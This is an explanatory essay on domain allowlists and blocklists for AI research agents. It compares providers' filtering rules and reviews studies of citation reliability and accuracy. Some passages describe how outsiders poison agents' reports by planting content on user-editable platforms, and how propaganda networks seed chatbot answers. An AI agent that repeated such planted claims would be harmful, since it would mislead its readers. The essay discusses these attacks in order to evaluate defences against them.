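# Restricting which websites AI research agents may cite: allowlists, blocklists and their costs

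## How research agents cite sources, and how domain lists restrict them

A research agent is an AI system that runs many web searches, reads pages and writes a report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity each offer one under the name "deep research". Few readers open the cited pages, as Seo, Jeong and colleagues note in *Verified Misguidance* (2026), so a report's value depends heavily on which pages the agent picked.

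Some designers leave that choice to the model and the search engine. Others restrict it by domain, the name that identifies a website. The World Health Organization's domain is who.int, and data.who.int is a subdomain, a named part of the same site. A designer can give the agent a list of domains it may use, a list of domains it may not use, or a request to favor some domains over others. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft build such controls into their products. The controls are similar, but small differences in their rules affect which pages a list lets through.

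### From question to cited report

*SurveyWeave* (2026), a paper on automating literature surveys, describes deep research agents as systems that repeatedly plan searches and read sources, then write a report grounded in what they found, usually dozens of web pages. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the process to three actions: search the web, fetch a page, stop. A search sends a query to a search engine and returns the top *k* results, each with a title, a web address (URL) and a short snippet of text. A fetch takes one URL and returns the content of the page. The agent goes back and forth between searching and fetching and collects what it finds in an evidence pool *D*. When it stops, the language model writes the report *r* from the original question *q* and the pool:

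*r* = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*q*, *D*)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training. In this picture, a page can reach the report only through a search result or a fetch, so those are the natural places to put a filter. But a model also remembers a great deal from training, and Yu and colleagues list filling gaps in the evidence from memory as one of the typical failures. A domain list can't prevent this, so an agent blocked from a website can still repeat what it learned from that site in training, either without a citation or with one that doesn't support the claim.

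Commercial products add steps around this loop. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user describes the desired result, and ChatGPT proposes a research plan that the user can edit before the run begins. During the run, the user can interrupt to change the focus or the permitted sources. The report includes links and a list of the sources used.

Developers who build their own agents work with the same parts more directly. OpenAI's developer guide, *Web search*, describes three actions: running a search, opening a page and looking for text within a page. Each citation in the answer includes the page's URL, its title and the citation's position in the text. OpenAI will also return every URL the model consulted, which is often a longer list than the citations. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the model usually runs one to three searches for a single fact and ten or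 more for comparative research. With that tool, the model can cite a page straight from the search results without fetching it separately, which matters when someone tries to restrict fetching.

### Support is not reliability

A citation can fail on citation support, which is whether the cited page contains what the report attributes to it, or on source reliability, which is whether the page can be trusted on the point at issue.

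Suppose a report states that a herbal supplement lowers blood sugar as well as a prescription drug does, and cites the blog of a company that sells the supplement. The blog makes exactly that claim, so the citation fully supports the statement, but the reader still has no good reason to believe it.

Most citation metrics measure whether sources support the claims that cite them. The standard metric is citation recall, which *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) defines as the fraction of claims that their cited sources support. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated deep research reports from 14 models on whether the links work, the pages are relevant and the facts are accurate, but not on whether the sources are reliable. An agent can raise its score on tests like these by citing any page that agrees with it, and for most claims such a page exists somewhere on the web.

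Seo and colleagues measured both properties on the same citations, so their results can show how much a support check misses. They gave ten models with web search 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities (public question-and-answer sites on subjects from medicine to programming) and collected 761,495 citations they could evaluate. A language model judged each citation's fidelity, their term for roughly citation support, by comparing the citing sentence with the source. To judge suitability, it classified the question's subject and the source's type, then looked up the pair in a table of ten subjects and six source types, where a personal blog may be suitable for a question about cooking but not for one about medicine.

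Of all citations, 30.6% distorted their source and 27.1% came from an unsuitable type of source. Because 19.8% of citations failed only on suitability, nearly three quarters of the unsuitable ones would have passed a support check. The ranking of models also depends on the test. Claude Haiku distorted its sources least often (12.3%), so a buyer who checked only support would choose it without learning that 30.1% of its citations came from unsuitable types of source, such as blogs. GPT-5 distorted its sources in 42.3% of citations, but only 8.0% of its citations came from unsuitable types.

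These figures come from models that answered single questions rather than writing long reports, and newer models have since replaced them. Seo and colleagues could retrieve only 58.3% of the distinct URLs, with failures concentrated on forums, so they regard their rates as lower bounds. More fundamentally, they judged the type of source rather than the truth of the page, so an endocrinologist's careful blog post fails their medical test while an outdated page on a government site passes. A fixed domain list makes the same approximation more coarsely, because it does not change with the subject of the question.

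### Allowlists, blocklists and preferences

An allowlist restricts an agent to the listed domains, while a blocklist permits every domain except those listed. Google Cloud defines the settings this way in its instructions for running Anthropic's models with web search.

In practice, allowlists and blocklists differ in how they treat websites that nobody considered when writing the list. For example, an allowlist of national health agencies excludes a regional hospital's page on storing insulin, while a blocklist of forums allows it, along with a content farm that went online last week. A page is on-list if its domain appears on the allowlist and off-list if it does not. These terms do not indicate whether the page is accurate, since the hospital may be right and the agency may be out of date.

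A domain list can also be either a hard restriction or a soft preference. A hard restriction is a rule that software enforces and the model cannot override. A soft preference is an instruction or score that favors some sources without excluding the others. Anthropic tells administrators that the standing instructions they write for everyone in their organization guide the model's responses but "are not an enforced restriction". An instruction there to "use only government sources" is therefore a soft preference.

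Software can also favor some sites without excluding the rest, by ranking them higher in search results. Microsoft's 2025 instructions for connecting an agent to a customized version of Bing describe this option alongside allowed and blocked domains.

In ChatGPT's deep research, the user can enter a set of websites, and research stays within them unless the option "Prioritize these sites, but allow full-web search" is on. With that option, ChatGPT gives the chosen sites more weight but also searches the rest of the web. On February 10, 2026, OpenAI introduced the ability to focus on specific sites, according to the release notes copied in Devicebase's *Updates to deep research* (2026).

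A setting's name is a poor guide to the kind of rule it applies. Google Cloud's *Google Search tool* describes its "preferred domains" setting as "a list of domains to restrict search results to", although the name suggests a soft preference. Google Cloud's *GoogleSearchTool*, the technical reference for the same product, confirms that the setting restricts results.

### Where a list can act

Developers most often restrict sources during the search itself, by sending a domain list with the request. The provider's software removes the results the list excludes, and the model works with the rest. A search result in Anthropic's format has fields for the address, title, date of last update and content, but none for what a filter removed. Neither the model nor the reader of its report can therefore tell whether few sources exist on a topic or the list excluded most of them, unless someone informs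 them about the list.

A list can also restrict page fetching, and the restriction is then visible to the model. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* returns the error "url_not_allowed" when a model requests a forbidden page. The tool also opens only URLs that have already appeared in the user's messages or in earlier results, so a model cannot get around a filtered search by guessing URLs.

Designers can easily restrict an agent's searches and forget its fetches, or the reverse. In Anthropic's desktop products, administrators can list the network hosts that the agent may reach. Anthropic notes that this list applies to web fetches but not to web search. The agent can therefore find pages that it cannot open, and Anthropic tells administrators to add the relevant hosts if they want the agent to read those pages. The list does not fully protect a report's reliability, because text from unlisted sites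 still reaches the model in the search results. Restricting only search also leaves a gap. An approved page may link to an unapproved one, and the fetch tool will open that link because it has now appeared in the conversation. A designer who wants a hard restriction has to set the list on both tools.

The third place to apply a domain list is the finished report. A program can compare every cited URL with the list without using the model. Handling an off-list citation is harder. If the program deletes the link, the claim stays in the report with no source. Deleting the claim may leave a gap in the argument, and sending the draft back to the agent requires another round of work. In every case the off-list page has already influenced the text, so checking citations at the end works better as an audit than as a filter.

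One user's report gives some reason to run such an audit. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the user reported that blocked domains appeared among the consulted sources in 13 of 213 test cases. This is weak evidence of a fault in OpenAI's filter, because another participant could not reproduce the problem and the user did not see it again in two or three later runs. But the user noticed the problem only by comparing the returned sources with the blocklist, and anyone who relies on a hard restriction can easily do the same.

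Finally, developers can use a list when training the model. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes an agent called DeepResearcher, whose developers trained it by reinforcement learning on the live web. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. DeepResearcher learned how to search from this feedback instead of following a script. A developer could build a list into such a reward, for instance by giving extra points for each citation to a site on the list. The trained model would then tend to cite those sites, but it could still cite others, and there would be no separate filter to inspect or switch off.

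### How entries match

A domain list is only as precise as the rules for matching URLs against its entries. Providers publish these rules, and as of December 2026 the rules differ on nearly every point.

OpenAI accepts up to 100 allowed domains or up to 100 blocked ones. An entry covers its subdomains, so blocking wikipedia.org also blocks en.wikipedia.org, which hosts the English articles. Domain filtering works only in the Responses API, one of OpenAI's interfaces for developers.

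Anthropic's *Server tools* goes into more detail and states no cap. An entry for example.com also covers docs.example.com, but an entry for docs.example.com covers only that subdomain, not example.com or api.example.com. A request may contain an allowlist or a blocklist, but Anthropic returns an error if it contains both. In web search, an entry can also include a path, the part of the address after the domain, so example.com/blog matches example.com/blog/post-1.

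Web fetch compares only domains, and an entry that contains a path never matches a fetch. If a designer wants only WHO fact sheets and enters who.int/news-room/fact-sheets as the sole allowed item on both the search and fetch tools, the search returns fact sheets, but the fetch tool refuses every page, including the fact sheets. On a blocklist, an entry for example.com/forum keeps the forum out of the search results but leaves every forum page open to fetching. An older copy of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* included support for paths, so a list written for that version may behave differently today.

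Parallel's *Source Policy* describes the most flexible scheme. Parallel, a company that sells web search to developers of AI systems, allows up to 200 entries per request across its allowlist and blocklist, and warns that filters can lower the quality of results. When a customer uses both lists, a page must match an allowed entry and no blocked entry, so a customer can allow example.com but block example.com/archive. Paths match whole segments, so example.com/blog covers /blog/post but not /blogroll. An entry can also be a bare ending such as .gov, which covers every site under that ending and counts as one entry. Parallel ignores a leading "www."

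Google's tool for conversational agents accepts up to 2,000 excluded domains but only 20 "preferred" ones, so it is far better suited to blocking sites than to allowing them. An exclusion overrides every other setting. TanStack, which publishes software that connects AI models to search services, says a single filter in Perplexity's search can hold up to 20 entries and can be an allowlist or a blocklist, but not both.

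| Provider | Cap on entries | Both lists in one request | Entries with a path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 100 allowed or 100 blocked | Appears in an example; no rule given | No rule given |
| Anthropic | None stated | No, returns an error | Work in search, never match a fetch |
| Parallel | 200 across both lists | Yes, a blocked entry wins | Work, except in the "turbo" search mode |
| Google Cloud | 20 allowed, 2,000 blocked | Yes, a blocked entry wins | No rule given |
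| Perplexity, per TanStack | 20 | No | Work |

### A worked example: semaglutide

OpenAI's guide illustrates these rules with a sample request about how doctors use semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy, to treat diabetes. The request's allowlist consists of pubmed.ncbi.nlm.nih.gov, clinicaltrials.gov, www.who.int, www.cdc.gov and www.fda.gov, and its blocklist consists of reddit.com, quora.com and wikipedia.org.

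The allowlist covers a respectable but narrow set of pages. PubMed is the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers, and a typical record contains the title, authors and abstract. ClinicalTrials.gov is a registry where researchers describe their trials and often post results. The remaining entries are for web pages of the World Health Organization and two US agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

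If a page must be on an allowed domain and not on a blocked one, as under Parallel's rule, the blocklist adds nothing here. None of the five allowed domains contains pages from Reddit, Quora or Wikipedia, so the allowlist already excludes all three sites, along with almost all of the web. When there is an allowlist, a blocked entry has an effect only if it removes part of an allowed site, as in Parallel's example of an archive.

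That reasoning assumes that both lists apply together. OpenAI's guide gives the caps as 100 allowed "or" 100 blocked domains, then sets both lists in the sample without explaining how they interact. If only the blocklist took effect, the agent could read the entire web apart from three sites, though the sample was apparently meant to limit it to five. Anthropic would reject a request with both lists. Parallel accepts requests in OpenAI's format and would apply its own rule. For a developer who wants these five sources, sending only the allowlist is the safe choice with any provider.

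The PubMed entry causes a more serious problem. An entry for a subdomain covers only that subdomain and whatever is beneath it. The list therefore excludes PubMed Central, the same library's free archive of full-text papers, because its address, pmc.ncbi.nlm.nih.gov, is next to PubMed's and not beneath it. The list also excludes the journals' own sites. SUSTAIN-6, a 2016 trial of semaglutide's effect on heart attacks and strokes in people with type 2 diabetes, appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An agent under this list can read the abstract on PubMed but cannot open the article at nejm.org. It will have the headline result but lack most of what a careful reader would want to check, such as the full tables of side effects and the results for subgroups of patients. Its source is reliable and may well support its claim, but the agent has read only a few hundred words of a long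 paper.

Listing the shorter domain ncbi.nlm.nih.gov would admit both PubMed and PubMed Central, along with everything else the library hosts under that name. But articles that are free to read only on a publisher's site, or not free at all, would remain blocked until someone added each publisher.

The entries that begin with "www." raise a similar problem. The FDA keeps approved drug labels, including Ozempic's, on accessdata.fda.gov, and the label is among the first documents to look for when researching how doctors use the drug. Parallel drops the "www." and treats www.fda.gov as fda.gov, which allows the agent to cite the label. Under Anthropic's rule, an entry for a subdomain covers only that subdomain, so www.fda.gov excludes the label. OpenAI's guide leaves this unclear. Listing fda.gov, who.int and cdc.gov without the "www." avoids the problem and uses no extra entries.

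Another semaglutide request in the same guide is for a long report on the drug's economic impact, and it uses no domain filter. The prompt tells the model to prioritize peer-reviewed research, health organizations, regulators and drug companies' earnings reports. The agent can open PubMed Central, a journal or the financial accounts of Novo Nordisk, which makes the drug. It can also open Reddit, because the choice of sites is left to the model's judgment.

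## The case for citing only approved sites

An allowlist moves most of the choice of sources from the model to a person or institution, who makes it in advance for every question the agent will handle. The best evidence for using one is a 2025 neurology experiment in which restricting the search to two websites made three models more accurate, though the experiment's design favored the allowlist.

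### What an approved list offers

An allowlist excludes new junk sites from the day they appear, before anyone has noticed them. Its maintainers have to judge only the sites they add, however fast the rest of the web grows.

An allowlist is also easy to audit. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) wanted every human annotator of their Japanese benchmark to work from the same evidence, so they fixed a list of 1,397 domains before searching and released it with the data. They admitted a domain only if an outside institution had vetted the site or its owner. For instance, Japan's domain registry issues addresses ending in go.jp only to verified government bodies, and the national newspaper association binds its members to editorial standards. The list also includes companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange and sites that Wikipedia's editors have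 repeatedly accepted as references. A reader who objects to a source can find and dispute the rule that admitted it. That is much harder with a model's judgment, which may change from one run to the next.

This kind of vetting establishes only who is responsible for a page. A listed company is accountable for claims about its own product, but it also profits from them. The annotators still had to choose among approved sources, and they favored government pages. Among the registry-verified domains, government pages made up 30.4% of the candidates and 38.0% of the pages the annotators relied on, while company pages made up 34.8% and 31.9%.

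Accountability is clearest when one institution runs the agent and publishes the sources. The UK government's assistant, GOV.UK Chat, uses only guidance from the government's own website. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record of how the system works, describes which documents the developers filter out. If the assistant repeats an outdated page, the government is responsible for the error and can correct the page.

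An assistant limited to approved sites can still give inaccurate answers. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% to 90%, but the team credits its data scientists and better models, and does not compare the assistant with an open-web version. *About GOV.UK Chat* tells users to double-check the answers. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group tested the assistant and concluded that its accuracy may still be limited, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026).

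An allowlist may also help a model that judges sources badly. An open search may return a clinical guideline, a news story and a clinic's advertisement for the same question, and such a model would do better with the guideline alone. If this is right, an allowlist should raise accuracy, and weaker models should gain the most.

### The neurology trial

*Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three Perplexity models that answer questions by searching the web. Sonar, the basic model, and Sonar-Pro were both built on Llama 3.3 70B, but Sonar-Pro could take in more source material. Sonar-Reasoning-Pro used DeepSeek-R1.

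Each model answered 130 neurology questions, half factual and half about hypothetical patients. It answered every question four times with the open web and four times with Perplexity's domain filter, which allowed only aan.com, the website of the American Academy of Neurology (AAN), and neurology.org, which hosts the AAN's journals.

For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to OpenEvidence, a medical assistant for health professionals that searches its own index of biomedical literature. Two neurologists rated each of the study's 3,640 answers as correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system or setting had produced it, and a third resolved disagreements. "Inaccurate" answers were incomplete or contained minor errors that could mislead. "Wrong" answers were incorrect or potentially harmful, or failed to answer the question.

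| Model | Correct, open web | Correct, two approved domains | Change in mean rating (scale of 0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% | +0.23 |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% | +0.08 |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% | +0.08 |

OpenEvidence scored 82.5%. All three Perplexity models improved significantly with the allowlist, and the weakest improved most. With the allowlist, basic Sonar scored within two percentage points of Sonar-Pro searching the open web, so on these questions adding the allowlist improved Sonar's score nearly as much as upgrading to Sonar-Pro.

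The allowlist did less to reduce the worst answers. Sonar was plainly wrong 11.7% of the time on the open web, and the allowlist cut that rate by about a third. In the two stronger models, the rate of wrong answers hardly changed. Their gain came almost entirely from inaccurate answers that became correct. If eight answers in a hundred move up one step and nothing else changes, the mean rating rises by 0.08, which is the rise in the table. A clinician who mainly fears dangerous advice would have gained little from using the allowlist with either of the stronger models.

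Masanneck and colleagues also examined how ratings varied with the sources an answer cited. Sonar's answers had half the odds of a better rating when they cited at least one nonprofessional source, such as a blog, news site or general health portal (odds ratio 0.50, 95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.66). They had about twice the odds when they cited a page from the AAN or its journals (2.18, 1.64 to 2.89). For Sonar-Pro, only AAN citations were significantly associated with ratings (odds ratio 6.85). For Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, neither kind of source was.

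This pattern fits the idea that weak models handle mixed evidence badly, but the odds ratios are only correlations. An obscure question may both lead the search to blogs and produce a poor answer. Comparing open and restricted runs avoids this problem because both used the same questions. It is unclear, though, why Sonar-Reasoning-Pro gained eight points from the filter when it showed no significant dependence on source type. The restricted search may have found the relevant guideline more reliably, or the analysis may have had too few contrasting answers to detect an effect.

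### Questions written from the allowed sites

The 130 questions came from an earlier study by three of the same researchers, *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* (Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki, 2025). They selected 13 AAN guidelines, picked five clinically relevant points in each, and wrote a factual question and a patient case for every point. The AAN publishes its guidelines on its website and often in its journals, so the designers of the later trial knew in advance that the two allowed sites contained the answers. Someone with an ordinary research question can't be sure of that before searching.

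In the earlier study, GPT-4o answered 60% of the questions correctly with no documents and 87% when it could search a store containing only the 13 guidelines. In the trial, which used the same questions, the two stronger Perplexity models scored 88% and 89% with the domain filter. Restricting the web to two domains thus worked about as well as giving a model the answer documents directly, although the models were different. The researchers had acknowledged in the earlier study that supplying these documents might have given their setup a slight advantage. They suggested restricting web search to authoritative domains as an improvement, which the trial then tested.

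Masanneck and colleagues address the overlap. They note that half the items are patient cases, which require the model to apply several recommendations to a situation instead of matching a page's wording. They also partly paraphrased the questions, and no model came close to a perfect score. OpenEvidence searches a much broader literature and performed similarly, and they take this as a sign that most of the gain comes from authoritative sources in general, not these two sites in particular.

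The patient cases rule out simple phrase matching as an explanation, and every Perplexity setup did worse on them than on the factual questions. But the recommendations needed for each case were still on the allowed sites. The comparison with OpenEvidence is harder to interpret. Its 82.5% is closer to the stronger Perplexity models' scores on the open web (80% and 81%) than to their scores with two domains. If most of the benefit came from excluding unprofessional sources, an index of professional literature should probably have done better. But OpenEvidence does not disclose its technical details, and its model may have been weaker. Masanneck and colleagues propose a better test, which would keep the AAN questions but allow only European neurology guidelines.

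The trial is also old for this field. The researchers ran the Perplexity models on March 18, 2025, and the better two already gained much less than the weakest. Newer models may gain even less, although the strongest of the three gained as much as the middle one.

More recent evidence gives some reason for doubt. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, in *Does the Citation Matter?*, collected the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results for 3,481 health questions. They used a language model to grade the answers against criteria written by physicians, and scored the cited pages on signs of credibility such as qualified authors and disclosed funding. The credibility scores were only weakly related to the accuracy and completeness of the answers, with correlations of 0.10 for one checklist and −0.05 for another. Overviews without citations did about as well as those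 with them. One explanation they consider is that Gemini, the model behind the Overviews, writes mostly from what it learned in training and finds matching citations afterward. If so, an allowlist would change the citations much more than the answers. But Agnoli and colleagues did not restrict any search, and their checklists measure how transparent a page is, so their findings are a reason for caution about the neurology result, not a failed replication of it.

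### An infection-control comparison from 2024

An older study seems to point against restriction. In *A head-to-head comparison of the accuracy of commercially available large language models*, Abosi, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) put 31 infection-control questions to Microsoft Copilot, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and OpenEvidence between December 2023 and January 2024. The questions were based on real calls to an Iowa hospital's infection-prevention team. Each system answered them once normally and once restricted to material from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Accuracy and completeness generally fell with the restriction. GPT-4's share of acceptably accurate answers went from 98.9% to 97.9%.

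The restriction was one sentence added to the prompt: "Follow CDC guidelines in the United States." This is a soft preference that only loosely restricts sources, because a model can follow CDC guidance from memory without opening the agency's website. Abosi and colleagues concede that the prompt may not have been the best approach.

The difference for GPT-4 is also tiny. Three reviewers rated 31 answers, which makes 93 ratings, so one percentage point is about one rating. An answer that was roughly half right counted as acceptable, and the reviewers could see which responses came from the CDC prompt. They also graded against their own hospital's policies, so an answer that followed the CDC could lose points where those policies differed. GPT-4's completeness rose from 90.3% to 94.6%. These results are little evidence for or against a hard allowlist.

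### Specialist indexes

OpenEvidence was the least accurate of the four systems in Iowa, which Abosi and colleagues attribute to its limited references. It works like an allowlist, except that it searches a collection the company has assembled instead of filtering the web. According to a review titled *OpenEvidence*, the company's founder says it began with free material from US agencies such as the CDC and the FDA, then added licensed content from publishers such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Licensing also gets the company past paywalls, which a domain filter cannot do. But such a collection is harder to audit than a published list of domains, because outsiders can't see exactly what it contains.

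Later comparisons of OpenEvidence with general models disagree. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes an NYU Langone study in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed both OpenEvidence and a rival specialist product. Part of that study used real physicians' questions and blinded physician graders. OpenEvidence alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest and asked for a retraction, but the lead researcher stood by the results. A later preprint found the opposite, but OpenEvidence helped develop and carry out its data collection and paid the physicians who graded the answers. *Performance of large language models as an information resource* covers a single hormonal condition. In that study, OpenEvidence gave no incorrect answers to clinicians' questions, but its competitors included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were long out of date by 2026. I would not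 expect a specialist index to beat a current general model on accuracy just because its sources are better.

A test of legal research tools suggests that a closed collection can improve the evidence in a report even when it does not improve the answers, which matters to anyone who has to check the report or rely on it in court. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three legal AI products with ChatGPT on 200 questions about US law, with lawyers and law librarians as blinded graders. Legal products often search only their own databases, whereas ChatGPT searched the open web. Both scored 80% on accuracy, but the legal products scored six points higher on average for the authority of their sources. ChatGPT had better sources only on questions that required the most recent information. However, the products differed in much more than their sources, and Vals AI has a customer relationship with at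 least one participant.

Curated libraries have also outperformed web search in studies, by varying amounts. In *WaterRAG*, a paper on water engineering, GPT-4.1 passed 64.9% of questions with no retrieval, 68.5% with online search and 72.8% with a simple search of a curated library. A better method of searching that library raised the score to 80.5%, a larger gain than the one from switching from online search to the library.

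Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, tested whether models could find errors that clinicians had marked in medical answers. The best retrieval setup caught 25.6% of the errors using a fixed library of research abstracts, clinical references and textbooks. It caught 17.4% using Google, which the researchers included to test whether filtering for endings such as .edu, .gov and .org would help. Such a filter is much looser than the Japanese list, since anyone can register a .org address. The comparison does not isolate the filter's effect.

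### Where approved lists work

The neurology questions covered a limited subject with a recognized authority that had already published the answers. The case for an allowlist is weaker when any of these conditions is missing.

When a subject has clear limits, the list of approved sites can be short enough for someone to judge every site on it. Two domains were enough for the AAN's guidelines. But a report on the economic impact of semaglutide needs clinical trials, regulators' decisions and company accounts, and no single institution vouches for all of them.

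A recognized authority gives the agent a standard to follow, but official sources can also conflict. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 questions about US law. On average, the models gave fully correct answers to 20.4% of the questions that required them to reconcile several or conflicting authorities, compared with 29.9% of the other questions. Every model did worse on the reconciliation questions. An allowlist of courts and legislatures would remove blogs but not these conflicts, so the model would still have to decide which rule controls.

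For an allowlist to help, the authoritative sources on it must also have answered the question. Wang and Chen (2026) found in *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* that models were about 90% accurate on questions from structured guidelines but only 50% to 60% accurate on questions from systematic reviews, which pool the results of many studies. Both kinds of source are respectable, but guideline writers have usually turned the evidence into a recommendation, while a review may leave the reader with an uncertain estimate. Approving the sites that host such reviews does not make their evidence clearer.

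If no approved site addresses the question, an agent under a hard restriction has only its memory to draw on. Even with access to the open web, ChatGPT sometimes told Vals AI that it could not find a particular law or judgment and then answered from memory. This will happen more often with a narrow list, a problem that *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examines using a curated Icelandic archive. An approved site may also give a wrong answer, as Huang and colleagues found on a university hospital's website.

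Masanneck and colleagues suggest choosing a new allowlist for each question. A small model would identify the medical field and the type of question, select suitable sources and pass them to the model that writes the answer. This would cover many more subjects than any fixed list could. But the small model would have to predict which authority has answered the question before any search, and if it chose badly, the writing model could not search elsewhere.

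## The case for blocking known bad sites and leaving the rest open

Nobody has assessed most websites. An agent with a blocklist can still use these sites and loses only those that someone has examined and rejected. When no recognized authority has answered a question, the agent can turn to a trade magazine or an engineer's personal site. A blocklist's maintainer also needs a reason for every exclusion, whereas an allowlist excludes millions of sites that nobody has judged.

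The evidence supports part of this case. Blocklists remove the sites on them, and in one experiment with a research agent, measured report quality dropped only slightly. But removing a site doesn't necessarily remove its claims. In a test described in the Global Disinformation Index's brief *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a blocklist removed nearly all the listed propaganda sites from a model's search results, but the model's rate of agreement with the propaganda didn't clearly change.

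### How often chatbots cite bad sites

No blocklist would be long enough if chatbots mostly cited unreliable sites. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, measured how often they cite such sites. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on subjects such as health, climate change and the war in Ukraine. Some prompts presented the user as wanting to check the claim, and others as already believing it. The researchers rated the cited domains mainly with a database of about 8,000 domains.

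Even on these subjects, low-credibility sites made up only 0.7% (Perplexity) to 2.3% (GPT-4o) of rated citations. Credible sites made up 71% to 86%, and the rest had ratings in between. A blocklist would keep that middle group, while a strict allowlist would exclude it along with the low-credibility sites.

However, these figures exclude unrated domains, which are the unfamiliar sites that a blocklist lets through. Small rates also add up over many citations. GPT-5 cited an average of 20 sources per conversation, and 15% of its conversations included at least one disinformation source. A research report with dozens of citations would have more chances to include one.

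The bad citations clustered on known sites. On the Ukraine claims, the four assistants cited about 130 disinformation sources, and roughly three quarters had ties to Russian propaganda outlets. That is partly because the researchers picked claims from Russian campaigns, but a blocklist of Russian outlets could still have removed most of them. A blocklist may be less useful with a stronger model. GPT-5's low-credibility rate was 0.4% in its slower "thinking" mode and 2.2% without it.

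### Blocking eight platforms

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested a blocklist on a research agent. They were concerned about security because research agents rely on a small number of publicly editable pages, which outsiders can use to influence reports. They also measured the effect on reports when software blocked the sites that host such pages.

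Researchers counted how much agents rely on user-generated content, which members of the public can post or edit, such as forum threads, wiki articles and videos. Across 176 questions, it made up 16.7% of the URLs retrieved by the open-source agent Co-STORM, 18.7% for STORM and 23.4% for OmniThink. More than half of it came from Reddit for all three agents. For commercial products, they could count only citations. User-generated content made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations but just 0.4% of those from OpenAI's deep research, or three out of 748. An agent can evidently write reports while citing almost no user-generated content, though outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filters these sites or its model rarely selects them.

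These shares would probably be lower for most research questions. Zhang and colleagues chose topics where community advice is useful and manipulation is profitable, such as canceling a Comcast subscription, choosing antivirus software or finding a good brunch.

In the blocking test, Co-STORM ran on all 176 questions with and without a blocklist of Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora.

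| Average per question | No blocklist | Eight domains blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| URLs retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Entries in the agent's knowledge base | 17.1 | 15.2 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Words | 547 | 514 |
| Rubric score (1 to 5) | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources | 0.604 | 0.585 |

Co-STORM did not run extra searches to make up for the blocked pages. Without the blocklist, it retrieved 2.1 user-generated URLs per question. The blocklist reduced its total by 2.3 URLs per question, so other pages did not replace the blocked ones. An agent that kept searching until it had enough evidence might lose less.

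Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that dropping user-generated content "degrades the quality of generated reports", which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.04 points on a five-point scale. They explain that their metrics are barely sensitive to the mix of sources. A small language model graded the reports on coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and they argue that its grades mainly reflect how well the writing model synthesizes whatever sources it has. The diversity score compares the meaning of the sources, so it doesn't fully capture how a first-person Reddit post differs from a company's help page.

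This explanation is plausible. A report on canceling a subscription could be fluent, relevant and detailed but omit a step that only former customers know about. However, if the metrics can't detect such a loss, the experiment can't show that one occurred. It shows that the reports drew on fewer sources and became slightly shorter. None of the four grades measured accuracy either, so the experiment would also have missed any gain in reliability. A better test would have people check the advice in both sets of reports, such as whether the cancellation steps work.

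The list was also much broader than the blocklist view requires. Zhang and colleagues blocked whole platforms because the public can edit them, rather than because anyone had judged them unreliable, and they acknowledge that this removes legitimate expertise. A list of sites shown to be unreliable would usually remove far fewer useful pages, so the small drop in the rubric score is mildly encouraging for blocklists.

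How many sources an agent would lose to a blocklist probably varies a good deal by topic and agent. STORM retrieved 48 user-generated pages more than once across the questions about canceling Comcast, but only one such page across the questions about weight-loss supplements. OmniThink retrieves an average of 5.9 URLs per question, nearly a quarter of them user-generated, so blocking user-generated sites could leave it with between four and five.

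### Propaganda networks in chatbot answers

The strongest candidates for a blocklist are sites that exist to spread false claims. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells the ratings, describes one such group in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The Pravda network consists of 150 pro-Kremlin sites that published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to the report, the network produces nothing original and republishes material from Russian state media, officials and influencers. Hardly anyone reads it, and one of its English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month. Blocking these sites would remove almost nothing of value from a research report.

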